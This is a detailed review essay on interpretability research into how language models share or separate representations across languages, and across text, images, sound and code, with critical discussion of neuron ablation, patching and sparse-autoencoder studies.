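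*z*<sub>book</sub> + (*z*<sub>German</sub> + *z*<sub>Dutch</sub> + *z*<sub>Chinese</sub> + *z*<sub>Spanish</sub> + *z*<sub>Russian</sub>)/5

and the concept survives intact. If they are inseparable, the average should be a muddle of five different representations. The team inserted the average at the position of the French word for "lemon", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". It did so with higher probability than when they used an activation from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts without changing the languages brought no such improvement, so the gain does not come just from smoothing out noise. Five other models showed it too, including Aya-23-8B.

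This set-up has a flaw because one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore came from the word the model had to produce. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The team inserted averaged activations into prompts that asked for a definition, and the model defined the inserted concept about as well as it defined an ordinary word. For both English and French definitions, the average included no words from the language of the definition.

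Concept patching can therefore show that a model can use a concept separately from the language it came in, but not that the concept is equally close to every language. The experiment would work just as well if *z*<sub>book</sub> were closer to English. The logit lens can detect such a bias but can't show what later layers do with it. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they favour English-biased concepts over literal translation into English as an explanation. However, this evidence is for simple nouns, and Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

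### How English is privileged

In the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, English has two advantages even though the languages share their middle features. First, the shared features that promote "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on additional features, such as one for writing "large" in Chinese. Second, the English quotation-mark features suppress other features that would lower the score of "large" in English and raise the score of its equivalent in French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

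Distances between activations also suggest a central role for English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that activations for other languages converge towards those for English in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, although Japanese and Korean do not converge fully. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, activations were closer to those for English in languages with plenty of training text than in other languages.

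How strong the bias appears depends on how it is measured. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's activations so that they resemble those of the last layer. The third did not use the vocabulary, but modelled each language's activations as a cluster and calculated which cluster a new activation most likely belonged to.

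The logit lens consistently gave English much more probability than the tuned lens and the clusters did, while those two favoured the language of the task. In Llama-3.1, for instance, the clusters already indicated the task's language in layers where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal.

Each method has a bias that could explain its result. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer's output, so it may show the language of the answer even when the intermediate state is English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters come from text in each language and may pick up traces of the input that have little to do with the computation. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method, if any, reflects what the model does, and they ran no interventions that might settle the question.

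When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2 gave English words a fairly high probability in many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. In Apertus, the clusters sometimes favoured a language that was neither English nor the language of the task, which doesn't fit well with English being a universal intermediate language. The English bias therefore seems to depend on the model, and findings from Llama-2 are a poor guide to how strong it is in others.

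### Subject-verb agreement in 29 languages

"Small" and "book" have close equivalents in most languages. Grammar is a harder test, because languages differ in which distinctions they mark. In Spanish, "I eat" is "como" and "you eat" is "comes", while a Swedish verb keeps the same form for every subject. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined how six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families choose the verb form in 29 languages.

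Each prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to supply the conjugated verb. For each pair of pronouns they compared, the team ran both prompts, copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other, and repeated this for every head. They kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and whose two forms differ in the last token.

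The score for a head is the share of the difference between the two runs that it restores. Let Δ be the logit of the right form minus the logit of the other form. The score is then

(Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>wrong pronoun</sub>) / (Δ<sub>right pronoun</sub> − Δ<sub>wrong pronoun</sub>)

Suppose Δ is 4 with the right pronoun and −4 with the wrong one, and copying a single head raises it from −4 to −2. This restores 2/8, or 25%, of the difference.

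Repeating this for every head gives a map of the model for each language. To compare two languages, the team correlated their maps, ignoring whether each head's effect was positive or negative. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter in the same proportions. Among the 24 languages that conjugate their verbs for the tested pronouns, the average correlation was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the contrast and the direction of the copying, and was highest for changing "I" to "you".

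The overlap is substantial, but individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Because the correlation ignores sign, a head that promotes the right form in Polish and suppresses it in Hindi counts as a match. The correlation therefore shows that important heads tend to be in the same places across languages, but it is weaker evidence that they do the same thing.

Gidi and colleagues examined the 20 most influential heads for each language. When the model was about to produce the verb ending, these heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with conjugation. The figure was 18% in the four languages without it (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), using a broader score that doesn't require two verb forms. This fits a circuit that carries information about the subject to the verb. Heads shared by two languages also divided their attention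 in very similar ways, with an average similarity of 0.93. But a high similarity is easy to reach here, because the team distinguished only the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and the last category received about 70% of the attention.

English falls between the two groups because it changes the verb only in the third person singular ("I speak" but "he speaks"), so the two cases can be compared within one language. In all six models, the English map was more similar to those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular than when the verb stayed the same. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether the languages need the same grammatical operation than on which languages they are.

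The pattern could also be due to noise. When the verb form doesn't change, swapping the pronoun may have little effect on the output, so the map for that contrast would be mostly noise and would correlate weakly with any other map. The low similarity among the four languages without conjugation also fits this explanation.

Unlike the comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and its smaller counterpart, this study found no consistent relationship between sharing and model size. Similarity rose with the number of parameters in some model families and hardly changed in others. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

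Gidi and colleagues studied only attention heads and used prompts that resemble a grammar exercise. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traced more of the computation in Gemma 2B, though only for English and Spanish. It found an attention head that writes whether the subject is singular or plural as a direction in the residual stream. MLP neurons then read that direction and promote the matching verb form. Changing the direction switched the verb between singular and plural in both languages.

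### A step that English needs and Chinese does not

If sharing depends on the operation, a model should use extra components for a step that only one of two languages requires. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this with English and Chinese in *The Same But Different* (2024).

They began with a task that works the same way in English and Chinese, supplying the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. For each head in BLOOM-560M, they measured how often it made a large contribution. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, and 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one, both in English. A good part of the overlap therefore probably comes from heads that are useful for almost any task, but the overlap was still greater for the same task in two languages than for two tasks in one language. Patching confirmed that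 largely the same heads played the same roles in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name and copying the other one.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same architecture and found very similar circuits. The models share no weights, so similar circuits can arise simply because the task is the same. Only in BLOOM did both languages use the same physical heads, which is what matters for anyone who wants to remove one language.

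The second task was to continue sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". English needs "walked", but the Chinese verb stays the same, so the model can repeat it. In Qwen2-0.5B, the team identified heads that copy the verb, heads that promote past-tense forms, and MLPs in the last few layers that seemed to help produce the English form, then ablated each group in turn.

| Ablated components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
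|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | Past-tense verbs fall by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of next tokens | Verbs fall by 202 places |
| Past-tense heads | The correct verb barely moves, but its present-tense form rises by 83 places | The correct verb rises by 5 places |
| Late MLPs | The correct verb comes first in 18% of cases, down from 58% | The correct verb comes first in 24% of cases, down from 25% |

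Ablating the copying heads harmed performance in both languages, while ablating the late MLPs harmed almost only English. However, the model was tiny and the test covered only 62 verbs. Even before the ablation, the model's first choice for the Chinese verb was right only a quarter of the time.

The late MLPs may also matter for Chinese in other tasks, since this task didn't require them in Chinese. The past-tense heads are less specific to English than their name suggests, since the tokens they promoted most included Chinese verbs followed by "了", a particle that often marks a completed action. The model might use the same heads in a Chinese sentence that required "了".

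## Where languages stay separate inside a model

When Zhang and colleagues ablated the last few MLPs of a small model, the model lost much of its ability to form the English past tense but handled Chinese verbs almost as well as before. Other researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one language and checked what a model loses without them.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through several models and recorded how often each MLP neuron was active. For a given neuron, take the fraction of tokens in each language on which it is active, and rescale these fractions so that they add up to 1. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the rescaled fraction for language *k*, the neuron's entropy is

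*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them has an entropy of log 7, or about 1.95, and a neuron active in only one has an entropy of 0. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were rarely active in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, that gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million.

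A neuron that responds equally to two languages has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, which can be low enough for it to count as "language-specific". As Andrylie and colleagues point out, language-specific neurons can therefore belong to several languages. In Llama-2, Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their language-specific neurons.

Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero. The model's text predictions worsened mainly in that language. They also had the model answer general questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

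| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language drops most when its own neurons are switched off, but the languages overlap considerably. Switching off the Spanish neurons harms French almost as much as switching off the French ones. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish score by a full point, even though the two languages are unrelated.

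In some cases, languages look much easier to separate. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B in which ablating Chinese-selective neurons made the tokens of a Chinese sentence about 44,000 times less probable on average (geometric mean), but those of an English sentence only 1.6 times less probable. The paper presents this one pair of sentences as an illustration.

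Zero may also be an unusual activation for some of these neurons, in which case part of the damage comes from the choice of zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces their activations with a language-neutral baseline rather than zero.

### Reading a language and writing it

With its Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, Llama-2 was asked about standing on the summit of Everest and answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The answer was still about standing on the summit, so the model had apparently understood the question but lost the ability to write in Simplified Chinese. This is only one example, and the study's two main tests can't separate understanding from writing, because both score text that the model produces or predicts.

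*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) used two tasks that depend more on understanding: judging whether one sentence follows from another and finding an answer in a passage. Changing the activations of language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo raised accuracy in languages with little training text by less than one point overall. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which such changes strongly affected generated text. But the aim was to improve performance, and neurons that can't improve understanding when amplified might still be necessary for it.

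*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* offers better evidence about the input side. It looks for neurons in Llama-3-8B that move activations from a language's own region into a region it shares with English, and for later neurons that move them back out. Switching off 1,000 of the first kind, 0.2% of all neurons, removed most of the difference in similarity between pairs of translated sentences and pairs of unrelated ones. Switching off 1,000 random neurons had almost no effect. So the model depends on particular neurons to bring a language into the shared region.

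Different languages share many of the neurons a model uses for reading and writing. The lists of 1,000 input neurons for Japanese and Dutch overlapped by 39%, compared with 23% for the output neurons. For Dutch and Italian, the overlap was 75% for input neurons and 51% for output neurons. The output neurons were also more selective for a single language, so writing seems to be more language-specific than reading.

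Gidi and colleagues found something similar for verbs, where the heads that raise the score of the actual word were less widely shared across languages than the heads that choose between two verb forms. Arora and colleagues found many language-specific neurons, but none that controlled the output language by itself.

### Questions a model can answer only in English

Separate pathways could also explain why a model can recall a fact in one language and not in another. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" In the paper's example, the model gets from Faris to the United States and then to Washington in English, but in Italian it goes through Canada and answers "Toronto". The weights must contain the fact, since the model can use it in English, but the model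 may be unable to retrieve it from the Italian prompt.

The team estimated how much each neuron and attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would help restore the right answer in a failed run if its activation were copied from a successful one. They then traced which earlier components fed into the important ones. The resulting circuits shared a large core of neurons across languages but also included neurons specific to each language. Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris example, one of these shared heads attended to neurons for the United States in English and to neurons for Canada in Italian.

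When the researchers amplified the United States neurons and suppressed the Canada ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the knowledge is intact and that attention fails to route the model to it. This goes a little too far, because the step that failed was getting from Faris to the United States, and the intervention gives the model the answer to that step. The result shows only that the model can get from the United States to Washington in Italian.

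The team tested the diagnosis more directly with a repair. They trained only the 40 most important heads, which hold less than 2% of the parameters, on 2,000 Japanese examples, and compared this with training the whole model on the same data.

| Training | Japanese accuracy | English accuracy | Average over eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.99% | 23.02% | 15.34% |
| Whole model | 22.35% | 12.30% | 15.17% |
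| Top 40 heads | 20.28% | 27.41% | 18.64% |
| "Bottom-100" heads | 17.05% | 26.67% | 17.58% |

Training in one language usually helped the others. Arabic examples improved Vietnamese by 5.6 points and Arabic by 3.7, which is hard to explain unless the languages share some components. The 40-head repair lowered the average on other benchmarks by only 0.85 points, compared with 24.58 for training the whole model. After whole-model training, accuracy on an English multiple-choice test fell from 74.7% to 6.1%, far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

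The last row weakens the case for misrouting by those particular heads. "Bottom-100" appears to mean the 100 heads with the lowest importance scores, and training them produced about two thirds of the average gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changing a few weights, regardless of which ones. Even the best version gets more than 80% of the questions wrong. The evidence is good that languages use many of the same components to recall facts, but weaker that misdirected attention is the main reason recall fails.

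### Are languages independent directions?

Sun and colleagues also got a correct Chinese answer to an Italian question by suppressing Italian neurons and activating Chinese ones. In that case, the output language could change without changing the content. This result does not show whether an edit to French would also affect Spanish.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined this using the vectors *u<sub>t</sub>* that a model compares with its final activation to choose the next token. For each pair of languages, they took translated words such as "dog" and "chien", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. This gives one direction for English to French, another for Spanish to Italian, and so on. They then compared the directions with the causal inner product,

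⟨*x*, *y*⟩ = *x*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*y*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which describes how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The formula gives less weight to dimensions in which all tokens vary a lot. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) look almost identical by the ordinary cosine, which is 0.98. Their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. In the theory behind the measure, two concepts are causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the other, and their directions should then be at right angles in this sense.

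The team compared all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in three models. The inner product was close to zero for most pairs of directions that shared no language, though the team presents this as heat maps and gives no average. Directions that share a language overlap by construction. If English, French and German each had an independent vector of the same length, the directions from English to French and from English to German would still be 60 degrees apart.

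Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-zero values are weak evidence on their own, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. They therefore focus on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. For example, passages in French and Spanish differ noticeably along the direction from Italian to Portuguese.

The simplest explanation is that related languages have similar words and spelling, so their token vectors differ in similar ways. Some of the overlap is even more superficial, as German capitalises its nouns and directions involving German overlap with a direction for capitalisation. The same string of letters can also be a word in one language and part of a word in another. These vectors belong to the output stage, where languages have to differ, so they provide little evidence about the middle layers. Adding a language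 direction to the model's activations raised the scores of words in that language but gave only limited control over the generated text.

All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study can't distinguish the effect of being related from the effect of sharing a script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script matters more. The overlap between the neurons for Chinese and Japanese fits this, since the two languages are unrelated but share many characters.

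For grammar, structural similarity between languages does seem to matter. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, transferred mechanisms for three grammatical constructions between languages in four models, and the transfer worked better between languages with similar structures. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on BLOOM in which similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons. Language relatedness is probably a proxy for several kinds of similarity, which affect different parts of a model.

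### Maths problems in different model families

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) found very different amounts of overlap between languages in models of similar size, even for arithmetic, which should favour sharing because the calculation is the same in every language. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school maths problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, between 60 and 202 per model.

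For each layer they studied, Bogdanov and Huang trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 to 12,288 features, of which at most 128 could be active on any one token. They then compared two languages at the same distance from the end of the reasoning, counted the features active in both, and reported that count as a percentage of 128.

| Model | Features active in both languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
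| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62%, rising with depth |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51%, rising with depth |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

To test whether the overlapping features function the same way in both languages, they copied the features' values from a run in one language into a run in the other and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the features function the same way, the change should be small. In Gemma, the swap changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama, it did so in only 9–18% of cases, but the swap affected fewer than ten features, compared with more than 110 in Gemma.

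Bogdanov and Huang also trained autoencoders to give similar features to the same problem in every language. This raised similarity at nearly every layer but did not reliably make the representations interchangeable. The disruption per swapped feature fell in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 14 of the 37 layers in Llama and Phi and in none of Gemma's 16.

Gemma's high overlap is probably weak evidence about arithmetic. About 90% of its features were the same even for different problems, and in one control, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same one. The most consistently shared features across the models were for things like the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces an answer. This may also explain why overlap in Qwen rises towards the last layers. The measurements come from text leading up to an answer in JSON, a data format that looks much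 the same in every language.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. The differences between model families are large, but the families also differ in training data and tokenisation. Because the study includes only one model from each family except Qwen, the effect of architecture can't be separated from the effects of these other factors. The amount of sharing may still matter in practice. According to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), circuit overlap helps predict whether a model that can solve a problem in one format can also solve it in another.

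### Early layers, late layers and the amount of training text

In Llama-2-70B, language-specific neurons are concentrated at the two ends of the model's 80 layers. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. This matches the antonym circuit, which is language-specific at the beginning and end and shared across languages in the middle. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) also finds the most overlap between languages in intermediate layers. But the boundaries are not sharp, since Arora and colleagues found language-specific neurons throughout the model.

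English has far fewer language-specific neurons than other languages. Tang and colleagues counted 836 for English in Llama-2-70B, and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that English has the fewest across the models it examined, while some languages with less training text, such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil, have very high proportions of these neurons in certain models.

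English may use much of the network while sharing most of that with other languages. The entropy method counts only neurons that are mostly inactive in other languages. If French and Chinese prompts activate most of the neurons that English uses, those neurons don't count as English, however important they are to it. A low count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs fewer neurons for the language it knows best. The maths study found that English had the largest set of parameters relevant to maths, and that languages with less training text had smaller sets.

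The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Before the repair, Qwen answered 8.8% of the two-step questions correctly in Hebrew and 10.0% in Japanese, although Japanese presumably has much more text in the training data. A language's resemblance to English may also matter. In Llama-3-8B, Dutch and Italian stayed close to English from the first layers to the last, unlike Japanese and Korean.

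## Representations shared between text, images, sound and code

Text in different languages reaches a model as tokens from one vocabulary, but photographs and sound recordings have to be converted into vectors that the transformer can process alongside text. How developers do this affects how to interpret a feature that responds both to the word "duck" and to a picture of one.

### How images and sound enter a language model

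Many multimodal models start from a language model already trained on text. A separate network, the image encoder, divides a picture into patches and produces a vector *v* for each one. An adapter then converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors. The simplest adapter is a single matrix *A*, which turns *v* into *Av*. The language model processes the converted patches like extra tokens in the prompt. Developers train the adapter on images paired with text, and sometimes train the language model further. They train other models, such as Chameleon and Fuyu, on images and text together from the start, which researchers call early fusion.

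Either kind of model could end up with similar representations for a picture of a cat and the word "cat". In an early-fusion model, this would suggest that the similarity came from training on mixed data. In a model with an adapter, the language model already has a representation of "cat", and the adapter learns to convert the picture into a form the language model can use, so the similarity is at least partly a product of the design.

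### Text features that respond to images

Templeton and colleagues chose four features in Claude 3 Sonnet as introductory examples, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. All four respond to pictures as well as text. The dictionaries were trained only on text, so they can't have created this connection, and Claude must represent these pictures partly along the same directions as text. The team chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

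Templeton and colleagues also describe features in Claude that are active both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussions of such vulnerabilities. If Claude depends on one of these features both to write insecure code and to discuss vulnerabilities, ablating it to stop the insecure code could also make Claude worse at explaining how to avoid vulnerabilities. Activations alone can't show whether Claude depends on the feature in this way.

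*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) examines pictures made of text, including ASCII art, which is built from keyboard characters, and SVG, a code format that describes pictures as shapes. Its main finding is that a feature active over the eyes of an ASCII face is also active for eyes in SVG code and in prose in various languages (quoted in Willison, 2025). The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

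Some comparisons of text and images are less direct than they appear. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a large overlap between the features active when LLaVA, a model with an adapter, defines an object such as a clock and when it describes a picture of one. However, the features for the picture come from LLaVA's written response, so both sides of the comparison involve text. The overlap shows that LLaVA uses similar features once it is writing about a clock, but is weak evidence of how it represents the picture.

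### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models map different kinds of input into one space in their intermediate layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from regions such as those for sight and hearing. They also propose that the model's dominant training language, usually English, anchors this space, so the logit lens can partly decode it.

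To test the first claim, they compared the activations for matching inputs at each layer, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched ones. For images, the measure is

average cos(*h*<sub>image</sub>, *h*<sub>its caption</sub>) − average cos(*h*<sub>image</sub>, *h*<sub>another caption</sub>)

where *h* is an activation vector. If matching pairs had an average similarity of 0.80 and mismatched pairs 0.75, only the difference of 0.05 would have anything to do with what the picture shows.

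Matching inputs had more similar representations than mismatched ones. This held for translations between English and Chinese, for 1,000 images and their captions in both LLaVA and Chameleon, and for 1,000 sound clips and their labels in the audio model SALMONN. Expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were also more similar than expressions with different values. Sentences were more similar to the correct logical notation for who did what to whom than to a version with two names swapped, which contains the same words. However, BLOOM did little better than chance on this last test.

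The evidence for an English anchor is more mixed. After a comma in a Python list, the logit lens ranked "and" above the code's actual next token in Llama-2's middle layers. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest token in the vocabulary was the right colour word in just over 20% of cases at best, which is still far above chance. The anchor also depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the intermediate layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English, and BLOOM had no clear anchor language.

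Wu and colleagues then used English words to change how models handled other inputs. The English words "good" and "bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as words from those languages did. The table shows their other interventions.

| Input | Intervention | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+" | Add the difference between the activations for two English number words | Over 90% of answers changed as intended, for example to "2+1" instead of "3" |
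| Python calls to "range" with one argument | Add the output vector for "start" minus that for "end" | 67% of 159 calls gained a second argument |
| Images with two colours, in Chameleon | Replace the activations for one colour using the words for the old and new colours | Both colours named as intended in over 80% of 48 cases |
| Animal sounds, in SALMONN | Add the difference between the words for two animals | The answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" became more likely to match the new animal |

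The arithmetic result is weaker evidence for a hub than the success rate suggests. Wu and colleagues intervened close to the output, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2. They take the added "+1" as a sign that the intervention affected the model's reasoning, but the model could also have added it because the "4=1+2" already in its output was incomplete.

The colour experiment has a better control, because the model usually still named the untouched colour correctly. If inserting "green" had just made the model more likely to write "green", it might have given that answer for either colour. Chameleon also learned from images and text together, so an adapter can't explain the result. However, the team replaced the activations in every layer from the chosen one onwards. The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector in place of part of an image, but the model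 may normally represent colours in images differently.

### Giving a task in text and applying it to an image

A model can also share its representation of a task between text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models five pairs such as "Greece: Athens", from which the models had to infer that the task was to name the capital. They saved the task vector, the activation at the token just before the last answer, and copied it into a run that contained only an image.

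There were six tasks, including naming a country's currency and the word for an animal's young. The results below are average accuracies.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Image examples in the prompt | Task vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | not supported | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 18% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 43% | 51% |

With an image alone, accuracy was 0–1%, and always giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 14%. The vector therefore carries information about the task that the models can apply to an image. It also worked better than putting the same text examples in the prompt, where the models often described the image instead of following the pattern.

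Luo and colleagues also emphasise that text examples can outperform image examples. In Idefics2, this advantage comes entirely from the task about young animals, where the task vector scored 62% and image examples 12%. Without that task, the task vector would average 48% and image examples 49%.

LLaVA and Idefics2 were each built from a language model trained only on text. When Luo and colleagues used task vectors from those language models, accuracy on images was 37% for LLaVA and 52% for Idefics2, at least as good as with the models' own vectors. So LLaVA and Idefics2 seem to have inherited their task representations from those language models. The result for Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model, suggests that this kind of sharing doesn't require an adapter.

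The task vectors are shared between text and images more than the activations for the examples they summarise are. In an intermediate layer of Idefics2, task vectors grouped mainly by task, whether they came from text or images, while the activations for the examples stayed separated into text and images.

### Sharing that an adapter imposes

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) isolated the adapter's role by connecting the image encoder CLIP to Gemma-2-2B-it, a 26-layer language model, and training only a linear adapter between them. They then applied dictionaries trained on text to the activations for image patches. They measured how accurately the dictionaries reconstructed these activations, how many features were active, and whether any of the three most active features described something in the picture.

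The image patches resembled text by all three measures from around layer 18 onward. Gemma's weights had never adapted to images, so this convergence must come from the adapter and the processing Gemma had learned for text. Text features in the later layers of a multimodal model are therefore not evidence that training on several kinds of input produced them.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same late convergence in Gemma even with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which could have made the adapter's task easier.

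Kravets and colleagues did not find it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the dictionaries reconstructed the image patches poorly at every depth. They conclude that Llama's representation space is harder for an adapter to target. Llama may also be able to use the patches in a form that a text dictionary doesn't capture.

They could impose the missing match by adding a term to the adapter's training objective:

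average over the chosen layers of ‖*e* − SAE(*e*)‖²

where *e* is the activation for an image patch and SAE(*e*) is its reconstruction by the text dictionary. With this penalty, image patches resembled text from the first layer in both Gemma and Llama.

To test whether the match affected the output, Kravets and colleagues edited Gemma-2-2B-it's activations for 100 photographs. In the patches that covered an object, they subtracted the text feature for that object or added the feature for a different one. A language model scored the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the description changed the object without inventing other details.

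| Image encoder | Removal score without penalty | Removal score with penalty | Replacement score without penalty | Replacement score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, text features gave reliable control over the description only after a training penalty had forced the image patches to match them. With CLIP, the penalty made the results worse. CLIP preserves little information about where objects are, so editing the patches that cover an object may miss its representation. When a text feature matched an object in the picture, the patch that activated it most was on that object in 20% of cases for CLIP and 93% for DINOv2.

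### The same task with different components

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, provide the main evidence against extensive sharing. They gave three models the same five tasks in text and in images, which were counting, arithmetic, locating coloured objects, recalling facts and judging sentiment. In the counting task, for example, a model might count the bananas in a list or in a picture. For each version of a task, they estimated the effect of every attention head and MLP neuron, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

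Overlap here is the share of all components in either circuit that appear in both, rescaled so that 0% means no more overlap than between random circuits of the same size and 100% means identical circuits. The average was only 18%. Overlap was close to zero for components that process the text or image data, 12% for those that process the question, even though its wording was almost the same, and 38% for those that produce the answer.

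Differences in circuit size could account for some of this. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and the image circuits 15%. Even if an image circuit contained every component of the text circuit, the overlap before rescaling would be only 7/15, or about 47%. The size difference probably matters less for the question, since image circuits are larger mainly because images have many more tokens.

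Early exposure to images did not prevent the separation. The circuits were largely separate both in Gemma-3-12B, whose language model learned from images during its original training, and in Qwen2-7B-VL, which started from a text-only model.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the circuits could substitute for each other. For example, they ran a text prompt using the text circuit's components for the data and answer, but the image circuit's components for the question. Performance hardly changed, nor did it change much when they exchanged the components that produce the answer. When they exchanged the components that process the data, performance fell to the level obtained with random components.

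These exchanges suggest that the models share more between text and images than the 18% figure implies. If the image circuit's components can also process the question in a text prompt, they work for both kinds of input, even though they are not the most influential ones for text. The models seem to have redundant sets of components. Ablating only the most influential components for a task in text might therefore leave others that could still perform it, especially when the data comes as an image.

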